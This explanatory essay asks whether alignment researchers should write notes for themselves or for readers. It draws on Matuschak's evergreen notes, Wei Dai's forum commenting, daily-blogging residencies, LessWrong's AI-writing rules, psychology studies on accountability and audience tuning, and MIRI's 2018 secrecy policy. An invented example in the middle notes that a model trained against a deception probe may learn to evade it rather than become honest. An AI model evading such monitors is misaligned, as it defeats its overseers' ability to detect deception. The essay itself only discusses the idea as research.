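# Writing private notes for yourself by default as an alignment research practice

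## What does it mean to write notes for yourself by default?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers post and discuss much of it on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion forum for alignment research, where fewer people can post. Many also work out their ideas there in public.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who studies software and working habits that help people think, recommends writing notes for yourself by default and writing for readers only when you have decided to. He publishes a large collection of his own working notes, which he introduces in *About these notes*. His advice is about knowledge work in general, so applying it to alignment research extends it.

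### Evergreen notes

The advice is part of a larger method built from what Matuschak calls evergreen notes. *Evergreen notes* describes them as notes that "evolve, contribute, and accumulate over time, across projects", unlike the transient notes that most people take. Matuschak acknowledges an enormous debt to the Zettelkasten, the slip-box of linked notes that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann kept. He explains in *Similarities and differences between evergreen note-writing and Zettelkasten* that he wanted his own term partly because he uses his system mainly to develop ideas for his own creative projects, while most present-day Zettelkasten users seem to him to write notes about other people's ideas.

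*Evergreen Notes*, another writer's digest of the method, lists Matuschak's five principles:

- Each note covers one idea. A note that covers too much hides connections and muddies the links to it, and a note that covers too little scatters them. Matuschak, in *Evergreen notes should be atomic*, offers no test for the right size, only trade-offs.
- Each note is about a concept. *evergreen notes* (2023), a plain-language guide, contrasts this with giving each book or author a note.
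- Notes link densely to one another.
- Associations come before hierarchies. If you sort ideas into categories at the start, argues Matuschak in *Prefer associative ontologies to hierarchical taxonomies*, you blur the ones that fit badly, and you may never see the new category that they would have formed.
- You write the notes for yourself by default, disregarding any audience.

The notes can be tiny. *Evergreen notes turn ideas into objects that you can manipulate* gives the example of a note called "Creativity is combinatory uniqueness", which its writer built on another called "Everything is a remix". If everything recombines what came before, then creativity must lie in how unusual and appealing the combination is. The note on creativity depends on the idea in the earlier note, and a link is enough to supply it.

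The fifth principle seems out of place beside the other four, which concern the shape of the notes and the connections between them. A person could follow those four while writing for the public. Matuschak explains in a separate note why he doesn't write his notes for the public by default.

### The argument against doing both jobs at once

Writing evergreen notes in publishable form from the start adds work to each note, though it could save a second pass if the notes later feed public writing. *Write notes for yourself by default, disregarding audience*, nishio's Japanese rendering of Matuschak's note, keeps his list of what this work involves. You have to supply all the background an outsider needs, including the parts that bore you, add qualifications, censor yourself, and spend effort on clear prose. Matuschak concedes that some of this effort is useful, since clearer writing usually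 involves clearer thinking, but he complains that it adds so much overhead that he often feels he has stopped making progress.

The failure shows up most when Matuschak is taking notes for a planned public piece. He writes a note on a single idea as though it were a section of the finished essay, or tries to give it all the context and clear prose that an outsider would want. He writes, "Then I often find that I can't write anything at all!"

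nishio's version closes with a pair of study questions, and one of the answers supplies a mechanism. Thinking about the reader is an extra mental load. On a topic that the writer cannot yet put into words even alone, the extra load is too much. The remedy follows from this: start at whatever level lets you write something, and build up from there.

When Matuschak understands a subject well, he says he can write for himself and for readers in the same pass. But this gives him the false impression that he can always do so. He therefore writes notes for himself "by default", and writes for an audience only when he chooses to.

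The evidence for this is Matuschak's account of his own writing. He reports no comparison between notes he wrote in the two ways, and he describes the problem as a common failure of his without estimating how many other people share it. The mechanism is plausible, and any researcher can test it by checking whether they stall most on the topics they understand least. If so, that would matter a good deal for alignment research, because much of the field consists of questions that nobody understands well yet.

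Matuschak mentions self-censorship in a list of things that take effort, next to filling in background. People who like his advice may also take it to mean that writing for yourself is more honest, but he doesn't argue for this, and that mention is the only support for it. Whether self-censorship also distorts the writer's conclusions is a separate question. A writer can stall over a draft for a week and still end up believing the right thing, or write fluently for an audience while drifting towards the views that audience likes.

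The difference affects who should take the advice. If stalling is the whole problem, an alignment researcher who writes posts easily has no reason to change. But if readers distort thinking, that researcher may need private notes the most, because nothing about the writing feels wrong. The honesty claim needs evidence that Matuschak's note can't supply, such as psychologists' experiments on how an audience changes thinking.

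### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has a half-formed thought about lie detectors for AI models: perhaps a detector becomes less reliable the more often developers use it to choose between models. The researcher and both texts below are invented. Here is the thought as a note to oneself:

> Choosing checkpoints with the lie detector makes it less reliable too, just slower than training on it. Best of 8 = 3 bits. Every week for a year = 156 bits?? Only if they add. They probably don't, the checkpoints are closely related. If they don't add, there's no idea here. Try two separate runs, same data. Does the probe rank them the same way?

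And here it is as the opening of a post:

> A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Developers can train one to flag deceptive answers. If they then train the model against the probe, the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest. Other researchers have already raised this worry. This post is about a milder use of probes that I think carries some of the same risk. Suppose a developer saves eight checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and deploys the one the probe rates most honest. Picking one of eight applies at most three bits of selection, far less than training does, but the bits might add up if the developer repeats this every week. I assume that the choices are roughly independent, which may be wrong for checkpoints from a single run. I have not run any experiments, and I am not suggesting that developers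 stop using probes.

The post had to define a probe and a checkpoint, mention earlier work, explain why training against a probe is a problem, and include a disclaimer to prevent a misreading. An outsider needs most of that, but none of it helps settle whether the bits add up, which the whole idea depends on.

The post also handles the doubt differently. In the note, the researcher uses "If they don't add there's no idea here" to decide what to work on next, and a rough experiment follows. The post turns that doubt into a hedged assumption and leaves out the experiment. This isn't dishonest, but a writer who is busy making an assumption sound reasonable isn't finding out whether it is true.

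The post is better in one way, because to write "some of the same risk", the researcher has to ask whether choosing between models affects a probe in the way that training does. With "wears it out", the researcher can skip that question in the note. Matuschak himself concedes this point about clear writing, and it's a real drawback of the private version.

### From notes to manuscripts

Matuschak advises putting off public writing until there is something to write up. In *Create speculative outlines while you write*, he describes adding each new note to one or more ongoing outlines, and starting a new outline when none of them fits. Notes accumulate in the outlines over weeks of ordinary work. When an outline feels ready, he turns it into a manuscript, so he never starts from a blank page.

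Ordering the notes takes little effort. Matuschak borrows a method from Robert Pirsig's novel *Lila*, whose hero has thousands of thoughts on slips of paper and cannot say where his philosophy begins. The hero takes two slips and asks which comes first, then compares a third with those two, and continues until all the slips are in order. Matuschak also quotes a Zettelkasten user who read about how to write books while working on one about nutrition. He added each note from that reading to an outline, which eventually held enough for a book on writing that he had not planned.

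Writers usually choose a topic and an angle, then look for material. Matuschak objects to the effort this takes, and also to the way an angle chosen in advance tends to determine the conclusion. An outline that grows out of finished notes leaves more room to reach a different conclusion. The nutrition writer's story shows that this can happen, though it is easier for a writer with no deadline or fixed question. An alignment researcher who must report on a particular experiment by a particular date will often have to start from the topic anyway.

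Small notes also make it easier to stop and start. Matuschak writes in *Evergreen notes permit smooth incremental progress in writing* that each note takes a few minutes and is fairly complete on its own subject, so the writer always has a stable place to resume. A long manuscript has parts at every stage of completion, and the writer has to recall them all each morning. Notes also make cutting less painful. Matuschak points out in *Evergreen notes lower the emotional stakes in editing manuscripts* that most of the text in a manuscript that grew from notes was never written for that manuscript, and whatever the writer deletes survives as a note.

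A note written for yourself still has to be complete on its own subject, so a scrawl isn't enough. In two years you will have forgotten the context that made the note obvious, and you will need some explanation, though much less than a stranger would. In the invented note above, "the checkpoints are siblings" may already be too terse for you to understand by then.

Matuschak also thinks that small notes protect ideas that are not ready for an argument. In *Evergreen notes are a safe place to develop wild ideas*, he observes that a new idea may be too vague to write down directly, and that the page can feel intimidating and the claims mushy. So he writes notes on small facets of the idea, which don't have to connect to anything at first, and links them as he goes. The notes also aid memory. In *Evergreen note-writing helps insight accumulate*, he argues that a leap of insight usually needs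 several half-formed ideas to develop side by side, but that a person struggles to hold more than a few in mind at once.

These notes are safe because they are small. Matuschak does not mention readers when he calls them a safe place, and a researcher could in principle get the same protection by posting small pieces in public, if readers would accept fragments.

### Who it is for, who can read it, how polished it is

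Matuschak posts his fragmentary notes publicly on his site, though he writes them mostly for himself. He tells visitors that if a note seems confusing, it's probably because he didn't write it for them, and he apologises for the tension. The advice is about who a note is written for, so following it doesn't require keeping notes secret.

*What is the garage?*, an introduction to a personal notes site that started in June 2021 under Matuschak's influence, describes how easily these things blur. Its author had assumed that every way of posting to a website was alike, because anything on the site was open to the public. In fact the author had been running together three matters: who a text is for, who will probably read it, and who could possibly read it. Polish varies separately again. The main combinations look like this:

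| Kind of text | Addressed to | Who can read it | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private note | Its writer | Only its writer | Usually low |
| Matuschak's working notes | Their writer | Anyone | Low |
| Draft for two colleagues | The colleagues | The colleagues | Middling |
| Polished post | Outsiders | Anyone | High |

These categories overlap, because a text written for readers can also serve its writer as a note. The blogger behind Across the Sundering Seas' *Learning and thinking and writing (sometimes in public)* regularly rereads old posts to recover what he was thinking at the time, and compares the blog to a public Zettelkasten. The garage author promises to hedge far less than usual in notes that anyone can read, which would suggest that who a note is written for matters more than who can see it. But that was a plan on the first day of an experiment, and the author admits that writing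 for others will be a hard habit to break and that the introduction is already aimed at the public.

In *Work with the garage door up*, Matuschak praises people who show their process, including the ways in which a project isn't working, over people who announce only finished results. He offers this as a way around a danger he titles "Pitching out corrupts within", which brings him closer to the honesty claim than his note on audience does. His remedy is to stop pitching, though, and he keeps publishing. He also passes on designer Maggie Appleton's argument that people who learn in public seem more competent than they are and get invited to things as a result, and says this matches his experience. Such rewards give the writer of public working notes a reason to care how the notes look, which the note on audience advises against. Private notes bring no such rewards, which is an argument for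 someone worried about honesty to go further than Matuschak does.

### Matuschak's doubts about note-writing

Matuschak is more critical of note-writing than many of its promoters. In *Note-writing practices provide weak feedback*, he argues that it gives weaker feedback than spaced repetition, a flashcard method that brings questions back at growing intervals. A bad flashcard annoys its writer within days, but a writer may not see a bad note again for weeks, and even then it is seldom clear whether the note led to any insight. He thinks evergreen notes do somewhat better, because their writer keeps revising them and notices when one is hard to revise. But an error in reasoning that the writer cannot see will survive any number of revisions, while another reader might catch it on the first day.

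Matuschak also distrusts the genre his own advice belongs to. In *People who write extensively about note-writing rarely have a serious context of use*, he complains that most people who write at length about notes have no serious problem outside note-writing to use them on. He says their main creative work is writing about productivity, and they offer the results to scientists whose difficulties they have never had. Luhmann, by contrast, focused on his research and published a couple of short essays about the slip-box near the end of his career. Matuschak doesn't think he is quite guilty of this, but he admits to slipping into the habit for weeks at a time. Alignment researchers have a serious problem of their own, which puts them in a good position to test his advice and gives them a reason not to take it on trust from someone who works on something else.

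Researchers can also be tempted to take notes that don't help them. Matuschak warns in *“Better note-taking” misses the point; what matters is “better thinking”* that taking notes is visible and fairly easy, and that it feels like doing something even when it is useless. He looked for the benefit among expert readers and found that none of them consistently writes about what they read, while most note-taking enthusiasts strike him as rather ineffective thinkers. He thinks writing probably gives some help to people who would otherwise be ineffective, but he is "not at all confident that the effect size matters".

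## Why do alignment researchers write for readers?

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, does much of his thinking in public. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts to the Cypherpunks mailing list from 1994, then to several other lists, and to LessWrong from 2009 onwards. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Dai writes that his best ideas came from taking part in forums like these. He was embarrassed to say so when people asked what he did, because he mostly commented on other people's posts and occasionally wrote his own. He decided that this was a productive way to do research, and recommended that others at least try it.

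Dai argues here that commenting on forums improves the commenter's own research, not that forums are a good way for a research community to communicate. He suggests thinking of commenting as something you do for yourself. Matuschak also advises writing for yourself, but he means addressing the note to yourself, whereas Dai means that you benefit from addressing somebody else.

### How commenting helps, according to Dai

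Dai's first reason is that commenting feels more like play than work to him, so he seldom has to push himself to do it. He says this is the reason least likely to hold for other people. He finds posts harder, and sometimes writes comments when he should perhaps be writing a post.

If you read a post intending to comment on it, you soon notice what it assumes that you don't know, and you learn it to avoid asking a stupid question. Someone writing a private note isn't under that pressure and can work around the same gap for months. Commenting also gives Dai a reason to keep up with research he would otherwise skip. He hadn't been following work on counterfactual oracles, a proposed design for question-answering AI systems that have no incentive to manipulate people through their answers, but he read the latest posts because he wanted to take part in a contest.

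Dai gets new ideas from this. An argument he makes against one post sometimes turns out to apply much more widely, and he expands it into a post of his own. Following many threads at once also lets him combine other people's partial ideas, as he says he did with updateless decision theory, his theory of how a rational agent should choose. By the time he has something new to explain, he has practiced explaining things to these readers and knows roughly what they already believe.

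All this comes from one person for whom the habit worked. Dai has no figures on people who commented as much and came up with nothing. The point about missing knowledge seems to me the most likely to generalise, since it depends only on a reader who dislikes looking foolish.

### The objection, and Dai's reply

One commenter agreed that Dai's strategy suits alignment, which seemed at the time to be short of ideas more than papers. But in many fields ideas are common, and the useful contribution is to show that one of them is viable and important. That often takes far more solitary work than writing a comment does. The commenter contrasted estimating a city's population by discussing it on a forum with taking a census. Similarly, in machine learning, people can debate how much a design change would speed up a model's learning, or they can train a model with the change and measure the effect.

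Dai agreed. He said he hadn't meant the advice for everyone and that a researcher could comment a little more without making commenting a main strategy.

The concession applies to a good deal of alignment research, and probably to more of it now than in 2019, since many more people in the field run experiments on language models. In the invented lie detector example, commenters might have told the researcher that the bits of selection don't add up, or that somebody had already tried the idea, but someone would still have had to do the two training runs.

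The same reader complained that forum discussions continue until two researchers agree, and leave a transcript that is useless to anyone else. Dai answered that people could distill such discussions into a few clear claims for others, and that most disagreements between traditional researchers leave no public record. The reader replied that in practice people don't distill them. LessWrong's developers later tried several tools for turning comment threads into posts and found them clunky.

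### Why many researchers stay away

Most of Dai's colleagues weren't following his strategy. At a research retreat, he found that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there posted and commented less than he would have liked, or not at all. He had no chance to ask them why, so in an earlier post, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, he guessed at the reasons from his own experience. Criticism can be harsh, and getting no response can be worse. Users vote on posts and comments, so you can feel that you have lost a debate because your opponent got more votes. Writing a comment takes more effort than talking, and the reply comes late or never. He later added the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

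That addition is in tension with his case for commenting. Dai responds to the fear of looking stupid by learning what he is missing, but other people may respond by leaving the forum. He recognised part of this problem, noting that people differ in how much these things bother them, so whatever deters careless, thick-skinned posters will also keep out some careful, thin-skinned ones.

Several researchers replied with their own reasons. Rohin Shah found that few people on the forums shared his view of the field, and he felt obliged to answer criticism that he didn't expect to find useful. He had once moved a public discussion with another researcher to private messages, and estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster. This was mainly because they could reply at once, but also because he could say things without justifying them when only one person had to follow.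 Afterwards he posted a distillation of the conversation. The chat was so compressed that he wasn't sure he would understand it two months later, so it wouldn't have worked as one of Matuschak's notes either.

Another researcher called posting "super-costly" because readers compare posts with those of the best-known writers on the site rather than with informal research conversation. That researcher also worried that votes would pull their research taste towards the average LessWrong reader's. Someone else avoided writing quick comments because the comments would contain mistakes and make them look bad.

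These researchers mostly described conversation, in person or by private message, as the alternative to writing for readers, rather than private notes. One participant defended writing by arguing that when you talk, you can easily be convincing even when you are confused, and can convince yourself too. A private note has the same advantage over talking, as long as its author rereads it.

### How polished does a post have to be?

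Forum research includes comments as well as finished essays, and Dai mostly writes comments. But the replies he got show that writers can feel pressure to polish even these.

Some people want alignment researchers to polish their writing more. In 2023 one writer told them that their field has no agreed basics to fall back on, so they should write down every step, explain each concept in several ways, and link to their assumptions, even to the point of self-parody. This advice is close to Matuschak's list of what makes public writing slow. The writer later added a note admitting that the post didn't cover how to share half-baked ideas.

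LessWrong users can share rough ideas in a quick take, formerly called a shortform, which is a brief informal post. They can also put "Half-Baked Idea" in a title or open by saying how sure they are. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, advises people who want to write quickly to describe what actually led them to a belief instead of hunting for evidence to justify it. In August 2019, about three weeks after Dai's post on commenting, LessWrong announced a writing day and linked to Dai's post in the announcement.

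Writers who post to get replies can also get fewer of them by polishing too much. One researcher in the disincentives thread noticed that finished results got few comments, and compared this with music forums, where people who ask for help get more replies than people who post their music. A rough post with an open question may attract more corrections.

### Publishing every day

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, once published a blog post every day for a month, mostly life advice. He had written one post before that, asking about ten people for feedback and spending about 20 hours on 5,000 words, or about 4 words a minute. Nanda reports in *Mini Blog Post 27* that he left the daily posts as rough first drafts and averaged 28 words a minute. The feedback on them was, if anything, more positive.

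Nanda's blogging project gives some support to the advice to publish often as a cure for perfectionism, but he says he is still a perfectionist and finds the lesson hard to apply outside blogging. He got faster by not editing, which he could have done in private, but only readers could show him that the flaws he had been fixing didn't matter much to them. Even so, he doesn't think going public is very important. It made the project more fun for him, but he has seen it make other people anxious, and he is happy to recommend a private blog or a few shared documents.

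The Inkhaven residency, held in November 2025 at the Berkeley campus of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, required residents to publish every day. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who coached there, explains in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* that residents had to write 500 words a day or leave. The organiser writes in *5 things i learned after 10 days of inkhaven* that there were 41 residents and that whenever someone proposed publishing every two or three days instead, the answer was no. A looser version called Halfhaven ran over two months, and *Halfhaven Digest 6 + Retrospective* reports that seven people, including its author, each wrote 30 posts.

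By Lightcone's count, Inkhaven authors wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that November. Their posts averaged 50 karma, the site's score from readers' votes, against 27.8 for the rest, and made up 11 of the month's top 20. So daily deadlines evidently don't stop people from writing posts that readers like.

I don't think the figures show that deadlines make posts better, though. The announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, encouraged people to apply if they had already written a post or two with more than 100 karma, and said residents weren't expected to post on LessWrong. At one post a day, 41 people write about 1,230 posts in a month, so most of their posts never appeared there, and the ones that did may well have been the better ones.

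Residents had mixed feelings. The blogger theguyforthis, in *I Went To A Writing Retreat And All I Got Are These*, thought a few of his smaller deadline pieces were all right and called most of the others slop. Lermen, in *I finished Inkhaven*, came away more convinced that it is worth putting your views in writing for others, and the pieces he wrote there included one on whether alignment will happen by default. But he was often very stressed by the evening, having found an idea late and finished just before the deadline. That is a poor way to work on the many alignment questions that need a week.

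### What private notes can't give

Gwern thinks the main difficulty is finishing. He often talks to people who have done impressive technical projects and would make a real contribution if they turned what they had just told him into a blog post, but they never do. He argues that because a project has many stages, small differences in how often people complete each one multiply. He compares a scientist who has a 50% chance of completing each stage of a paper with one who has a 60% chance, and says the first ends up with one paper and the second with ten. For the six or so stages he lists, the ratio is closer to three to one, which is still large. Having a reader gives people a reason to complete the last stages.

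Readers also correct mistakes. A new machine learning blogger told Dai that knowing readers might correct them made them check whether each post made sense, which probably removed a lot of beginner's errors before anyone saw the posts. Readers can become collaborators too. Shah's fast private exchange began as a public discussion under a post, and might never have happened without that post.

For people without a job in the field, public writing is evidence of ability. Inkhaven's advice to applicants treated a record of well-received posts and comments this way. Public writing can also attract readers, which even good private notes cannot do. Another commenter on Dai's post had met a reader from the Czech Republic who claimed to have read more of the commenter's words than of the philosopher William MacAskill's.

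Public writing also helps newcomers. Lightcone estimates that learning the basics of alignment from public material took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Lightcone was asking for donations when it repeated this estimate, but it is easy to believe that the time fell, since researchers had previously passed on much of the field in conversation.

Some of these benefits can come too early. *When you should not write on the EA Forum*, about a sister forum for people trying to do the most good, argues that ideas need independent thought before a community discusses them, and that earlier feedback can do harm. It adds that you may know better critics than the forum's readers. A researcher with two sharp colleagues can get much of the correction from them, though not the public record.

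### The rise in AI-written posts

Forum readers now have far more to read. Lightcone reported in December 2025 that the amount of new content submitted to LessWrong had more than tripled during the year, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* describes scanning 15 to 20 new posts a day, most with long, vague titles, and wanting to leave. The volume makes it harder for an unknown researcher to get noticed, and readers can no longer infer much about a writer from fluent prose.

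LessWrong's first response, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI text and told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Moderators enforced it unevenly. Under LessWrong's 2026 policy, authors must put AI-written text, including their own text after heavy AI editing, in labelled blocks. Software rejects posts, even by established users, if too much of the text outside those blocks looks AI-written. Authors may still use AI for research and light edits. The EA Forum (2026) is more permissive. Since July it has run posts through a detector and labelled them partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, leaving readers to decide.

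LessWrong's moderators argue that a post is testimony, because readers want to know what its author believes. If a language model wrote a confident sentence in the post, a reader may ask why the author is so confident, and the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident of it at all.

Nanda objected to the new rules because he feared having to label several popular posts as AI-written. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it in his own style, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was fine and that his posts hadn't triggered the detector. So a researcher can talk an idea through alone and leave some of the tidying to a model, which removes part of the overhead Matuschak complains about. Adding qualifications, another chore on Matuschak's list, is harder to hand over. The moderators warn that a model may add ones that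 change the meaning, and that authors often fail to notice.

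## Does an audience make thinking less honest?

Matuschak's note leaves open whether self-censorship changes what a writer ends up believing or only what they say. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, draw this distinction for intelligence analysts who answer to colleagues. A change in belief is more serious for a researcher, because someone who only softens a view in public still knows what the view is.

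### Expecting to justify your views

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify your views to someone. In 1983 Philip Tetlock compared people who knew their listener's politics with people who didn't. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, those who knew moved their stated positions towards the listener's and thought no more deeply than usual. Those who didn't know kept their positions but thought in more complex ways, apparently because they anticipated objections.

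A later experiment also included people who had taken a stand before they wrote down their thoughts. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The experimenters told one group that their answers were confidential and untraceable. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. They knew either nothing about this person's views, or that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others rated the policies first.

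Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how such considerations fit together. The policy ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers indicating more liberal views.

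| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Policy rating, thoughts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies moved about 0.7 points towards a liberal listener's views and 0.4 towards a conservative listener's. Those expecting a stranger hardly moved, but their thoughts were the most complex. When people rated the policies first, expecting any listener made their thinking simpler, and they seemed to be collecting reasons why they were right. Rating the policies first did not simplify the thinking of people who expected no listener.

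People shifted toward the listener's position only if they had written their thoughts down first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to adopt it without much thought. The shift shrank but did not disappear when the analysis accounted for what they had written. People expecting a liberal listener listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts, compared with 0.78 for people expecting no listener. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that participants were trying to see the issue as the listener would, and were adopting some of that view themselves. This is more creditable than flattery, but it is a bigger problem for a researcher who hopes to keep private opinions separate from public ones.

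The experimenters had also promised every group that the written thoughts would be confidential. Only the ratings would go to the other participant. So expecting a conversation changed writing that the listener would never see. A researcher who already plans to defend an idea in a post may therefore write about it differently even in a private file.

People expecting a conversation felt more nervous and uncomfortable than the others but also had more fun (3.93 out of 7, against 3.15). This may partly explain why some alignment researchers enjoy forum discussion and others dread it.

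### When accountability improves judgment

More complex thinking isn't always more accurate. In *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), 160 undergraduates made predictions about people, including the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read facts that other students had judged irrelevant, such as how often the student played tennis. These facts made the predictions less extreme, and the effect was larger among undergraduates who expected to justify their answers. Those undergraduates also responded more to additional facts that did matter, so they were using more of the information but were no better at telling which of it was useful.

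An alignment researcher who tries to satisfy every imaginable commenter could make the same mistake and weaken a well-supported claim with irrelevant considerations.

The extra thought helped in other tasks. Tetlock and Boettger describe earlier studies in which accountable people remembered more of the evidence in a legal case and no longer gave too much weight to what they read first. In another study, they made more accurate predictions about other people and had a more realistic idea of how far to trust those predictions. But Psych Safety reports that in the legal study, which used a murder trial, thinking improved only if people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict.

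Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and identified when accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should care about accuracy, and more about how people reached a judgment than which one they reached. It should also be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask, and few audiences meet all of these conditions.

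Later evidence is mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found many desirable effects on individual decisions. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, gave professional regulators a task with conflicting and incomplete information, and accountability improved their recall and stopped them from favouring whatever they had read last. This result is useful because many of the other experiments used students. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that accountability had no significant effect on moral judgments, whether people had to answer for their reasoning or for the outcome.

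The findings may be mixed because accountability corrects only some kinds of error. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* notes that it reduces biases that come from ignoring relevant information or not paying attention to how you are deciding. If so, expecting readers might help an alignment researcher notice a neglected control experiment, but would help less if the researcher started with the wrong concept.

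### Saying is believing

People also adjust their descriptions to suit their listeners, which psychologists call audience tuning. A professor who knows that a colleague likes a new student will probably describe that student's behaviour in class favourably. Experiments on the "saying-is-believing" effect test whether a speaker in this position then remembers the behaviour itself as better than it was.

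Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, ran their first experiment with 65 students at the University of Cologne. Each student went through these steps:

1. The experimenter mentions in passing that a volunteer called Armin likes another volunteer, Michael, or that Armin doesn't like him.
2. The student reads an essay about Michael made up of six ambiguous passages. In one, for example, Michael could seem either adventurous or reckless.
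3. The student writes a description of Michael, without naming him, so that Armin can pick him out from a group.
4. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the student hears whether Armin succeeded.
5. The student writes down as much of the original essay as possible, in its exact words.

Two coders then rated the descriptions and the recalled essays from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive), without knowing what each student had heard about Armin. The descriptions averaged 1.00 when Armin liked Michael and −0.86 when he didn't. Among students who heard that Armin had succeeded, the recalled essays differed in the same direction, averaging 0.84 and −0.63. Among students who heard that he had failed, they averaged 0.16 and 0.00 and did not differ reliably. These students had slanted their descriptions just as much, so slanting a description was not enough to distort memory.

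Writing the message seems to be necessary for the effect. Higgins and Rholes, who first demonstrated it in 1978, found no bias in people who expected to write a message but never did. People who wrote one still showed the bias when they first tried to recall the original information two weeks later.

In their second experiment, Echterhoff and colleagues told 66 students that Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee hairdresser. The students slanted their descriptions for both audiences. When Armin was a fellow student, recall averaged 0.91 if he liked Michael and −0.82 if he didn't. When he was a hairdresser, the averages were 0.75 and 0.29, again not a reliable difference. Students who trusted Armin's judgment of people showed more bias. This trust seemed to explain part of the gap between the two audiences, although the effect fell just short of statistical significance. A third experiment,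 which varied Armin's success and his group, gave the same pattern.

Being aware of the slant only partly protects against it. In a 2002 study by Alexander Todorov, which Echterhoff and colleagues describe, some participants were explicitly told to write what would suit the audience. Their overall impressions of the person were not biased, but their memories still were.

Other psychologists have replicated the basic result many times, in countries including Germany and China. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, compared typing with talking. They recruited 80 students in Tianjin and dropped ten who were suspicious of the set-up. Each student described one person to a listener by typing and another face to face, and the listener's attitude biased the student's recall both times. When the listener liked the person, recall was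 further from neutral after talking (3.17 points, against 1.76 after typing). When the listener disliked the person, it was further from neutral after typing (2.10 points, against 0.78 after talking).

Yin and Liu think anonymity explains this, because it makes people less restrained about being negative online. But if nearly everyone's recall leaned toward the listener's view, the gap between the two groups was a little under four points in both cases. The students may have been kinder face to face, where the listener could also react with gestures and expressions. The figures therefore give little reason to think that typing distorts memory more than talking does. They also can't show how writing for nobody would affect memory, since every student had a listener.

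An alignment researcher who describes a mixed result to forum readers known to favour the method is in a similar position to the students. The result is open to interpretation, the readers are peers whose judgment the researcher probably trusts, and upvotes suggest that the message got through. Later the researcher may remember the method as having worked better than it did. But technical results are usually less ambiguous than Michael's character, and a researcher can go back to the data, whereas the students had only their memories. A private note would help for the same reason if it recorded what the researcher thought of the result before describing it to anyone.

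### Closed rooms at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, tried a collective version of writing without an audience. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's leader, gave several reasons for the policy, not all of them about honesty.

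One concern was that research could do harm. A better understanding of how to aim a powerful AI system might also help somebody build one, and it can take years to find out where an idea leads, so MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, the researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only before releasing it.

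Soares also gave focus as a reason. He wrote that people don't realise how much of their attention goes to how their research will look to others until they have spent a long time in a closed room. He also wanted researchers to stop feeling that they had to justify their intuitions to a wide audience, and to spend less time on explanation. This is closer to what Tetlock studied, but Soares didn't consider the gain in attention a major reason on its own. Most of the inhibition he described came from fear of what others might do with an idea, and a researcher who works on something harmless doesn't need to worry about that.

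He also thought outsiders would lose little. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism into a few equations.

The reports of freer thinking come from people who had chosen the policy, in a post that was also recruiting engineers. The reports describe how the work felt, and nobody compared ideas developed in secret with ideas from elsewhere. In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had been most excited about, and its leaders began looking for more promising approaches. Difficult research often fails in the open too, so this doesn't show that the secrecy was a mistake, but feeling free to think didn't produce the results MIRI had hoped for.

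Soares expected keeping work private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge how well they worked together, get outside feedback, and raise money from donors who could no longer see the work. Other researchers would lose insights that might have sped them up, and there would be social difficulties and extra administration. He said MIRI would try to make up for the losses in recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but would probably face the other drawbacks in full.

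Readers of the announcement added objections. One, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, expected to end up duplicating MIRI's unpublished insights. Another pointed out that young people learn whether they suit the field by reading its work, and suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe. A later critic objected to secrecy among colleagues, describing a rule against asking one another what they were working on, and argued that people could have said they had a secret project without saying which one. Someone else replied that such rules are normal in classified government work.

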